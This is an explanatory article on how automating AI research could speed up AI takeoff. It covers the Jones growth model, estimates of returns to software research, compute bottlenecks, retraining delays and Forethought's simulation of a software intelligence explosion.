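# Returns to automated AI research and the speed of AI takeoff

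## What is the research feedback loop, and why does the speed of takeoff depend on it?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly matching human AI researchers to far exceeding them. Forecasters disagree about whether it will be fast, lasting from months to a year or two, or slow, lasting many years or decades. A fast takeoff would leave very little time for laws, labor markets and safety testing to adapt.

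AI companies now use AI systems for part of the work of building better ones, which can then do more of that work. Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed is about this feedback loop, which speeds up or slows down depending on how much each improvement helps with the next.

### How a frontier lab makes progress

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides their work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next).

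A researcher has an idea, such as a new way to filter training data, and someone writes the code for it. The lab then trains small models with and without the change and compares them, because testing every idea at full size would cost far too much. Many ideas fail, and some help small models but not large ones. The lab combines the successful changes in a large training run, which produces the model it releases.

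Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US government's catalogue of occupations, breaks this cycle into six categories and more than sixty tasks, some as specific as watching a training run for faults. This detail is useful because AI may take over some of the tasks years before others.

AI research needs chips, mostly to run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest was experiment compute, the computing power a lab uses to test ideas. Researchers compete for it, which is why it comes up in nearly every argument about takeoff.

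### Software progress and effective compute

A lab can get a better model by training with more computing power or by making better use of the power it has. Software progress is the second kind of improvement, and it comes from better algorithms, data and training methods. For example, Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computing power to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models.

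Researchers usually express software progress as a saving. If a new method reaches the old level of capability with half the training compute, software efficiency has doubled. Multiplying the efficiency gain by the training compute gives effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

A lab that doubles both its chips and its software efficiency has four times the effective compute. It can train a model that would have needed four times its original number of chips under the old methods.

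Ho's best guess is that software efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The interval is wide partly because companies often do not disclose how much compute they used to train a model, and because the statistical methods rest on shaky assumptions. Ho also suspects that better data accounts for much of the gain, so "software progress" is a safer term than the more common "algorithmic progress".

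### The loop

Better software makes AI more capable. More capable AI provides more research labor, either because each system is a better researcher or because the lab can run more of them on the same chips. That labor produces further software improvements, which make AI more capable again.

People often call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, but the term has become ambiguous. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development with no humans involved. It is already happening by the first definition but not by the last.

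Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom wrote that note, prefer to ask whether there is a self-sustaining acceleration. That means progress would keep speeding up even if the lab hired nobody and bought no more chips. When improvements in software alone drive it, the usual name is a software intelligence explosion. A feedback loop does not guarantee one. AI can improve AI every year, and progress can still slow down, if each round of improvement makes the next round harder by more than it adds to the supply of labor. (The next section puts this into an equation.)

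Every link in the loop can weaken. AI may help with only some parts of research, leaving a human bottleneck in the rest. Chips for experiments and good training data may also run short. The METR note identifies the step from more capable AI to faster discovery as the most uncertain. It finds none of the arguments for a bottleneck overwhelming and concludes that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

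There is also a larger loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which are used to train better AI. This loop is already operating, but Cunningham and colleagues expect it to run more slowly than the research loop, which is why the argument about fast takeoff is mostly about software.

### Five things called a speedup

Companies and researchers now publish many figures for how much AI speeds up their work. They are often not figures for the same thing.

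AI's speedup looks largest when measured by time saved on a single task. For example, an engineer can get a small charting tool in twenty minutes instead of a day. But people use AI where it helps most, and for things they would never have bothered to do by hand. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives examples from METR's office, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. AI may speed up such work more than twentyfold without the result being worth much. A METR survey (2026) therefore asked technical workers separately about speed (how much less time tasks take) and value (what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable).

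Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up all of the coding work taken together. It is lower because it averages the charting tool with code that could ruin an expensive training run, which people still check carefully. In one of Kwa's calculations, AI speeds up low-stakes coding by a factor of about 23 and high-stakes coding by a factor of just under 3.

Labor uplift covers everything researchers do, so an uplift of 2 means they get as much done as if they thought and worked twice as fast. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If code and other work were always needed in fixed proportions, even instantaneous coding could only double their output, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. For the main estimate, Kwa instead assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, so that output grows with the square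 root of the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, which under this assumption would multiply output by about 2.8, the square root of 8.

(Working 2.8 times faster is not the same as having 2.8 times as many colleagues. Some steps have to follow one another, and extra people cannot do tomorrow's step today.)

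Researchers who work 2.8 times faster still share the same experiment compute, so software progress speeds up by less than 2.8 times. Kwa estimates the speedup with a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt: with compute fixed, research speed scales as labor uplift to the power 0.55. By this rule, a labor uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times faster, and doubling research speed would require a labor uplift of about 3.5.

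The last measure is the overall pace of progress, the rate at which AI capability rises compared with its rate before AI contributed much. Capability also rises because companies train on more chips, and faster research does not directly speed up growth in the number of chips. Suppose that software and chips had each supplied half of earlier progress. Making software progress 1.8 times as fast would then make overall progress only 1.4 times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) set out to measure this overall pace, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives METR's central estimate as roughly a doubling.

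Kwa's starting figure is itself in dispute. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, objected that AI may write code 1.5 times as wordy as before and that perhaps half of it has very little value, which would leave only about 2.5 times as much real code. The same arithmetic then gives much smaller numbers all the way down:

| Quantity | If 8× code means 8× useful code | If it means 2.5× useful code |
|---|---|---|
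| Coding uplift | 8 | 2.5 |
| Labor uplift | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Speed of software progress | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Overall pace, if software supplied half of earlier progress | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The exponents are guesses, and the order is only a tendency. AI also helps with work other than coding; if it sped that work up by a factor of 1.3, Kwa's labor uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. And if a company gets more chips at the same time, its overall pace can rise by more than its software progress does. Still, 8 times as much code does not mean 8 times as fast progress toward superintelligence, because the gain shrinks substantially at each of the three steps in between.

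### From Good to Davidson

The idea of the loop dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Most of the later debate is about whether the explosion is certain to follow, since each successive design could be harder than the last, even for a machine that is better than people at designing machines.

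In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single system improving itself might quickly get ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected improvement to come from the whole economy, with no single system contributing more than a small part of it.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the dispute as one about a quantity: the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much additional thinking power a mind gets by putting its thinking power into improving itself. The illustration is the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. Yudkowsky sketches three cases:

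- With k below 1 there is a fizzle. Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing, and reinvestment soon stops paying.
- With k slightly above 1 there is what Yudkowsky calls combustion, a view the paper attributes, with some caution, to Hanson. Growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the economy's thinking.
- With k well above 1 there is an explosion. The argument here is that evolution went from early hominids to modern humans without needing exponentially more effort at each stage, and that humans, unlike AI, could never reinvest their discoveries in better brains.

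The middle case is hardly slow by ordinary standards, since Hanson's prediction was a world economy that doubles every month to every year.

Yudkowsky disclaims any argument by analogy, but the delay in the reactor has a close parallel in AI research. The reactor's k was 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. If none had been late, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The speed of a self-sustaining reaction therefore depends on its delays as well as on k. In AI research, the delay is the time that experiments and training runs take, so a feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself could still run slowly.

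The 2013 paper lacked numbers. Tom Davidson, then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, supplied some in January 2023 with a compute-centric model of takeoff. In the model, AI capability rises with effective compute. Spending on research improves both chips and software, following equations that economists use for innovation in general, and AI takes over a growing share of the research as it improves. Davidson defined takeoff as the period from when AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that getting from the first point to the second takes 10,000 times more effective compute.

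The resulting odds were about 15% for a takeoff of under one year and 60% for one of under five years. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, summarized the forecast as about three years. Davidson's takeoff begins earlier than the one defined at the start of this section, which is closer to the period from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson's best guess for that period was less than a year.

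Two results of the model surprised people who had taken "gradual" to mean "slow". First, progress can be continuous and still be fast enough for takeoff to finish within a year. Second, a faster takeoff can end later. With the difficulty of full automation held fixed, making takeoff two years shorter delayed its end by about three years, because AI that could help with the research arrived later.

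### Where forecasters part ways

Suppose two forecasters agree on everything about today's AI, and also that once AI does all the research, software efficiency will first double in six months. One expects each later doubling to take 20% less time than the one before, and the other expects it to take 20% more. Fifteen doublings, a gain of about 33,000-fold, would take two years and five months under the first forecast and thirty-six years under the second.

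Observing current models would not settle the disagreement between people who disagree about the speed of takeoff, because it concerns what happens when research effort grows far beyond anything in the record. They disagree partly about the returns to software research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last, but when AI does the research, each doubling also supplies more research labor. If the returns are above 1, the supply of labor grows faster than the amount needed and fully automated research speeds itself up, roughly as in scenarios such as *AI 2027*. The estimates that Ho reviews fall on both sides of 1.

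A forecaster could accept high returns and still expect a slow takeoff, because even a million AI researchers would be of little use if they were all waiting for chips. Whether the forecaster is right depends on how far extra labor can replace experiment compute. A chip shortage would hardly matter if the two are close substitutes, but it would be the main constraint if they are strict complements, meaning that extra labor is useless without more compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how substitutable they are using a decade of data from four labs.

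Progress also depends on research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue and drawing the right lessons from the results. Anthropic describes it as an area where people are still ahead of AI. Better taste produces more progress from the same chips, so a forecaster who expects AI to acquire it will worry less about compute. Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if AI lacked research taste, since most advances are incremental and come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. But in one study that Ho discusses, most of the measured efficiency gain from older language models to modern ones came from two changes, the move to the Transformer design and a better balance between model size and training data. That study left out gains from better data and later stages of training, where incremental work may well matter more.

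## When does AI that improves AI speed up, and when does it slow down?

The research loop speeds up if better software adds research labor faster than it uses up the easy improvements. Most attempts to settle whether it does start from an equation the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth.

### The Jones model

Let S be software efficiency and L the amount of research labor. The equation is then

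growth rate of S = a × L^λ × S^(−β)

The constant a only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect a smaller gain, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way and sometimes make the same discovery. With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

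The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. With β at 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

Take first a lab whose researchers are all human and whose staff never grows. S^(−β) falls as S rises, so progress keeps slowing down. To keep growth steady, the lab has to hire. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β) and each doubling of L multiplies it by 2^λ, so the two effects cancel if S doubles λ/β times for every doubling of L. This ratio is the returns to software research:

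r = λ/β

(If the staff grows at a steady rate, cumulative research effort doubles as often as the staff does, so this is the same r as in the previous section.)

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of L gives

growth rate of S = constant × S^λ × S^(−β) = constant × S^(λ−β)

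Each improvement raises the growth rate of efficiency if r is above 1 (that is, if λ is larger than β) and lowers it if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate.

This derivation only requires that extra efficiency turns into extra labor, not that AI becomes smarter than people. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labor explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound on what could happen, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

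The equation also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that r above 1 is not enough for progress to speed up if labor and experiment compute are complements. But companies will probably keep buying chips, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a model with fixed compute as conservative in that respect.

### A worked example

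Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Let λ be 1. If r is 1.4, then β is about 0.71 and each doubling takes about 0.82 times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, then β is about 1.43 and each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long. With a first doubling of six months, the totals are:

| Gain in efficiency | r = 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
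|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 4.9 years |
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 2.4 years | 5 years | 27 years |
| 1,000,000-fold (20 doublings) | 2.7 years | 10 years | about 550 years |

The totals in the first and last columns differ by a factor of less than three after five doublings, but by a factor of about 200 after twenty. So someone watching the start of an explosion could have trouble telling which column it would follow.

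At r = 1.4, each doubling takes about 0.82 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The total, 1 + 0.82 + 0.82² + ..., is about 5.6 times the length of the first doubling, or two years and nine months. At that point the equation gives infinite efficiency.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would really happen. The equation can at best describe part of the curve, because software has limits. No program will ever make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top human expert. As software approaches its limits, further improvements become harder to find and r has to fall below 1. Some problems also have to be solved in order, and chips can only run so fast, so even unlimited labor could not produce unlimited progress in an afternoon.

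But progress could accelerate for a long stretch before reaching a limit. If r stayed at 1.4 until efficiency had risen a millionfold, the rise would take 2.7 years, and a limit above that level would make no difference to people living through it.

### The same r can mean fast or slow

A value of r above 1 means that progress accelerates, but how sharply also depends on λ. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The paper, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. It finds that progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 17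 months of full automation.

In that example r is about 1.4, as in the table above. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is hard to reconcile with using λ to account for duplicated work. In Jones's model, λ is at most 1. With r and the first doubling unchanged, setting λ to 1 increases the time to reach the tenfold pace from 17 months to about 22. Setting λ to 0.3, the median in the simulation described next, increases the time to nearly six years.

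### Forethought's simulation

Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, and Tom Houlden extended the Jones model to estimate how much progress a software intelligence explosion would produce before it ran out. Their scenario, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assume the number of chips stays the same from then on.

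Three inputs matter most. The first is the initial speedup, meaning how much faster software progress becomes when the company starts using this AI. The other two are r and the distance to the limits of software efficiency. A fourth, less important input is the gain from adding more researchers in parallel, which is λ reduced to account for limited experiment compute.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
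|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel labor (λ, reduced) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. Each run draws a random value for each input and follows the resulting path. At least three years of AI progress, roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, happen within one year in about 60% of runs and within four months in about 40%. At least ten years of progress happen within one year in about 20% of runs and within four months in about 10%.

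These are years of overall progress, from software and chips together. Forethought assumes that each supplied half of recent progress, so software alone has to make six years of its usual progress to match three years of both.

Critics objected that the exercise was much more elaborate than its evidence justified. The estimate of how far software could improve includes a guess that better learning algorithms could beat the brain's by a factor of 3 to 30. One critic asked why the factor could not be 300, or 3 million, since known physical limits hardly constrain it. The critic worried that casual readers would see a long paper with a simulation and conclude that there was evidence about the size of the explosion.

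Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code, and that the paper was long because it approached each input in several ways. The simulation made it easier to see what the guesses implied and easier for other people to try their own. But Davidson agreed that the estimate of the limits was especially speculative. The true uncertainty was much wider than the simulated range, and allowing for it would put more probability on very large explosions.

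Davidson reran the model after raising the top of the range for improvements beyond human learning from 10 to 16 powers of ten. Of the two headline figures, the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years in one rose by about ten percentage points.

The three-year figure depends mostly on the initial speedup. With every input at its median, progress hardly accelerates after that, because the first doubling of software makes progress only about 3.5% faster, later doublings add less, and r drops to 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. The eightfold initial speedup alone would give eight years of software progress in the first year, or four years of overall progress. The evidence for this speedup includes a survey of five researchers, whose estimates of the effect on overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, and a calculation from the growth model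 that gave 15 times. Forethought chose a lower median partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, blame the persistent disagreement among experts on a lack of strong evidence. They say that empirical work on the question, including work with the Jones model, has used flawed data and models.

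### When people still do part of the research

Until AI does all the research, research labor (L) does not rise in proportion to software efficiency (S). Suppose that doubling S increases L by only 41%, which is half a doubling. The exponent in the growth equation is then λ/2 − β, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2. AI can therefore be a real help to researchers while the feedback loop is still too weak to accelerate progress.

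Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out what it would take to get past this stage. The standard Jones model treats all research labor as interchangeable, so enough beginners can replace any expert. In Tadepalli's example, this implies that some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that all contribute to the result, and separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency gains let AI do more work with the same chips on tasks it can already do. Capability gains let AI take over tasks that only people could do before.

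A lasting acceleration needs both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost at once, and research is held up by the tasks people still do. If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks and nothing can make up for a missing one, research can never go more than ten times as fast as it did with people alone. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labor over more tasks. The human share of the work has to keep shrinking quickly, but it doesn't have to reach zero, and in Tadepalli's model it never does.

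Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return that must be above 1, and estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both conditions held in 49% of simulated cases, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases.

The capability figure seems less certain than its size suggests. It comes from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, AI takes over about 60% of the work still left to people each time the horizon doubles. This assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI, and that the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests are representative of AI research in general. If some short tasks, such as deciding which experiment to run, are hard for other reasons, people will keep doing them for longer than the estimate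 implies.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, similarly find that bottlenecks from hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances fast enough. Their model covers the wider economy, and higher output in it also funds more research.

Gradual automation also uses up some of the gains before full automation arrives. According to Davidson, this makes takeoff slower if the other inputs stay the same. When Forethought ran a version of its simulation in which AI's contribution builds up over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to about 30%, but this version also assumed higher returns and more room for improvement because it started from earlier, less advanced software.

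### The time it takes to retrain

Some software improvements help immediately, such as better tools for an existing model or a cheaper way to run it. But a better training method doesn't help the AI researchers until the company has trained a new model with it, and training a frontier model takes about three months.

In Forethought's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), Davidson estimates how much retraining would slow the loop. Davidson assumes that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. With retraining, the training run also has to take half as long for the whole cycle to become twice as fast. The company can achieve this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the computation, and so in half the time, instead of training a smarter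 model. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software would have been enough to double the pace, the company now needs two.

The delay is also much longer if full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have had a reason to shorten their training runs. Davidson built simple spreadsheet models of this case, with software progress already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. With one set of inputs, software went to infinity in 5 months without retraining, 10 months with retraining if the first training run lasted 30 days, and 16 months if it lasted 100 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs become shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining are large. All of this assumes that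 a company can shorten a run by splitting the work among more chips at once. If it cannot, the delay could be much longer.

Producing good training data may also take time. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI beyond human level can no longer learn from human experts and will have to produce better data than any that exists. It predicts that this will slow an explosion but not stop it.

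Ord shows that such delays change the form of growth as well as its timing. The Jones equation treats improvement as continuous, but real improvements arrive in steps. Ord calls the time needed for one cycle of AI improving AI the generation time. If each cycle takes at least a week, only about 52 fit into a year, so efficiency at the end of the year is finite no matter how much each cycle adds. Efficiency can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough.

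Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI can keep shortening the cycle of AI improvement indefinitely. An AI system may be able to redesign the tools around it in seconds, but those gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same, and improving the model takes months. Ord finds it more plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortens the cycle, continue for a time at a steady but much higher percentage rate, and finally level off. Progress could still be very fast. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never increased again, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

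## How large are the returns to software research?

Most estimates of r, the returns to software research, have central values between 0.8 and 1.6, and their intervals usually include 1. Researchers also disagree about which corrections to apply when adapting these estimates to a lab where AI does the research, and the choice can change an estimate by a factor of three.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

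*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) provides the figures that most later work starts from. Its estimate for computer vision is the easiest to follow.

Earlier work had found that software efficiency in vision doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting the people who published on computer vision, because nobody has records of the hours spent on vision research. They identified them using the tags "computer vision" and "deep learning" in OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. Their results imply that the number of these researchers doubled about every 13 months.

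If effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates for a long time, r is the ratio of the two:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort = 13/9 ≈ 1.4

(The doubling times appear upside down because a shorter doubling time means faster growth.)

The ratio alone doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is, so Erdil and colleagues started with a wide distribution of possible values, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37, and updated it using the one growth rate they had. They did the same for three other fields. They had enough data on the chess program Stockfish to fit the growth equation directly.

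| Field | Period | Growth of efficiency | Central r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | doubles every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | doubles every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | doubles every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | 1998–2018 | doubles every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
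| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.83 | about 0.58–1.07 |

The highest figure, for SAT solvers, has a weak basis. Its two-year doubling time is the usual figure for hardware, applied to algorithms because of a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

The chess data are much better. Stockfish's developers estimate how many rating points each new version gains, and a known relationship converts rating points into extra computing time. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests run each day on the project's shared testing platform. Simply dividing the growth rates would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times their fitted value, because effort and efficiency did not grow steadily together. The other four fields have only an average growth rate, so nobody can check them for the same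 error.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* relies most on its estimate for computer chess, which it calls weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. But that estimate measures research effort in experiments rather than hours of thought, so it cannot show how much progress far more labor would make with the same experiment compute.

These returns are high compared with those in other research. The same methods give about 0.25 for the US economy as a whole. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses 1.25 as its default for software, citing Erdil and colleagues.

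### An estimate for language models

In a 2025 essay calling for experiments, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill extended this work to language models in two ways. One, which counted papers on language processing, gave a central estimate of the returns that was above 1 and higher than for vision or reinforcement learning, but with a very wide interval.

Their other estimate measures effort inside OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. To combine the two, Ho and Whitfill assumed that each input matters in proportion to what the company spends on it. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute was 59% of the total. A more careful count, which includes stock pay and leaves out staff who do no research, gives about 75%. They settled on a compute share of two thirds.

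With those weights, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, or 1.66 doublings. Ho and Whitfill assumed that software efficiency grew threefold a year, or 1.59 doublings. Dividing 1.59 by 1.66 gives an r of about 0.96.

But that describes a company whose chips and staff are both growing. If AI researchers multiply while the chips stay fixed, and labor supplies a third of research input, each doubling of labor adds only a third of a doubling of input, so the effective r is about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill apply the same reduction to all their estimates, including those from paper counts, and all fall below 1.

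The threefold figure for software comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 measuring how well models predict text, and found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months. Their 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to an efficiency gain of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold a year.

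### From vision research to AI researchers

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in March 2025 that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does the research. Forethought's simulation, which has a median r of 1.2, builds on that argument. Davidson and Houlden started from the vision estimate and corrected it five times.

| Correction | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
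| Computer vision estimate | – | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI smarter as well as cheaper | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No new, larger scale of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first correction is needed because the growth equation measures how much research labor a lab can run, whereas the vision figure measures the compute needed for training. A lab that doubles its training efficiency can train a better model on the same chips, and a model of a given ability also takes less compute to run. Small machine-learning experiments suggest the combined effect is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of AI researchers, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2.

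The second correction adds fine-tuning, prompting and the tools built around a model, which the vision figure leaves out.

The next two corrections lower the estimate because the supply of chips would stop growing. In the past, each increase in hardware let researchers look for methods that work only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy ones. An OpenAI study of image recognition partly removed this effect by holding performance fixed, and found a doubling time of 16 months instead of nine, which gives a correction factor of 9/16.

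The last correction allows for the fall in returns that the simulation assumes as software nears its limits.

These judgments are defensible, but the answer is close enough to 1 that changing a single one can determine whether it is above 1. Leaving out the post-training correction would lower the final figure to about 0.8. Using 1.7 or 2.5 instead of 2 in the first correction would give about 1.0 or 1.5. The simulation's range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, is just the median divided and multiplied by three.

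Forethought disagrees most with Ho and Whitfill about how much to lower the estimated returns to account for experiment compute. Forethought lowers them by a quarter, and Ho and Whitfill by two thirds. Using the larger reduction would bring Forethought's final estimate to about 0.5. Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller one by arguing that the most important experiments are nearly as large as a frontier training run, and that labs have never been able to run more of those each year because frontier runs have grown along with the supply of chips. They also think post-training work depends less on such experiments.

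### Faster software progress raises r

The threefold figure for language models now looks low. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists three sources for a figure of roughly three- or fourfold a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But in a review for Epoch AI the same month, Ho collected newer estimates, and most are higher. Aaron Scher's median is 16-fold. A 2025 paper by Ho and others gives 6-, 10- or 20-fold, depending on the method. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker still get threefold, with an interval from 2 to 40.

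Eth and Davidson had objected that estimates of r relied on too low a rate of software progress. Ho now agrees, and with a best guess of tenfold a year expects r to rise "several-fold". The effect seems smaller in the OpenAI calculation. Going from threefold to tenfold a year means going from 1.6 doublings a year to 3.3, so r roughly doubles. Keeping the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute the same, the results are:

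| Growth in software efficiency per year | r if labor and compute both grow | r if only labor grows |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

The 2-fold and 50-fold rows show the ends of Ho's 80% interval. With Ho and Whitfill's correction for compute, r exceeds 1 only if efficiency grows more than thirtyfold a year.

That interval is hard to narrow with public data. One method is to find models of similar ability and see how much less compute the later ones needed. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that single comparison to a full year implies a more than 200-million-fold improvement. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* uses the median across many comparisons for this reason, but it still has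 to leave out proprietary models whose training compute outsiders can't estimate well.

The other method fits a statistical model to all the data at once. Ho's version assumed that every lab has equally good software at any given time, which is false. Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

### Progress that comes from scale or data

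Suppose the rate were known exactly. It would still be unclear how much of it came from research.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. In small training runs of 10^15 operations, the Transformer needed about a sixth as much compute for the same result. In runs thirty times larger, it needed about a twenty-sixth. So a lab that discovered nothing new, but used thirty times as much compute in its training runs, would record a fourfold rise in software efficiency.

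Some software improvements save more compute in larger training runs, and estimates of r credit researchers with the efficiency gains that come from this growth in scale. Those gains would not occur with a fixed number of chips, so the true r for a software intelligence explosion would be lower. Not every improvement helps more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) was about the same at every size they tried. But their largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, and they extrapolated the results to 10^23, roughly the size of the largest training runs in their data.

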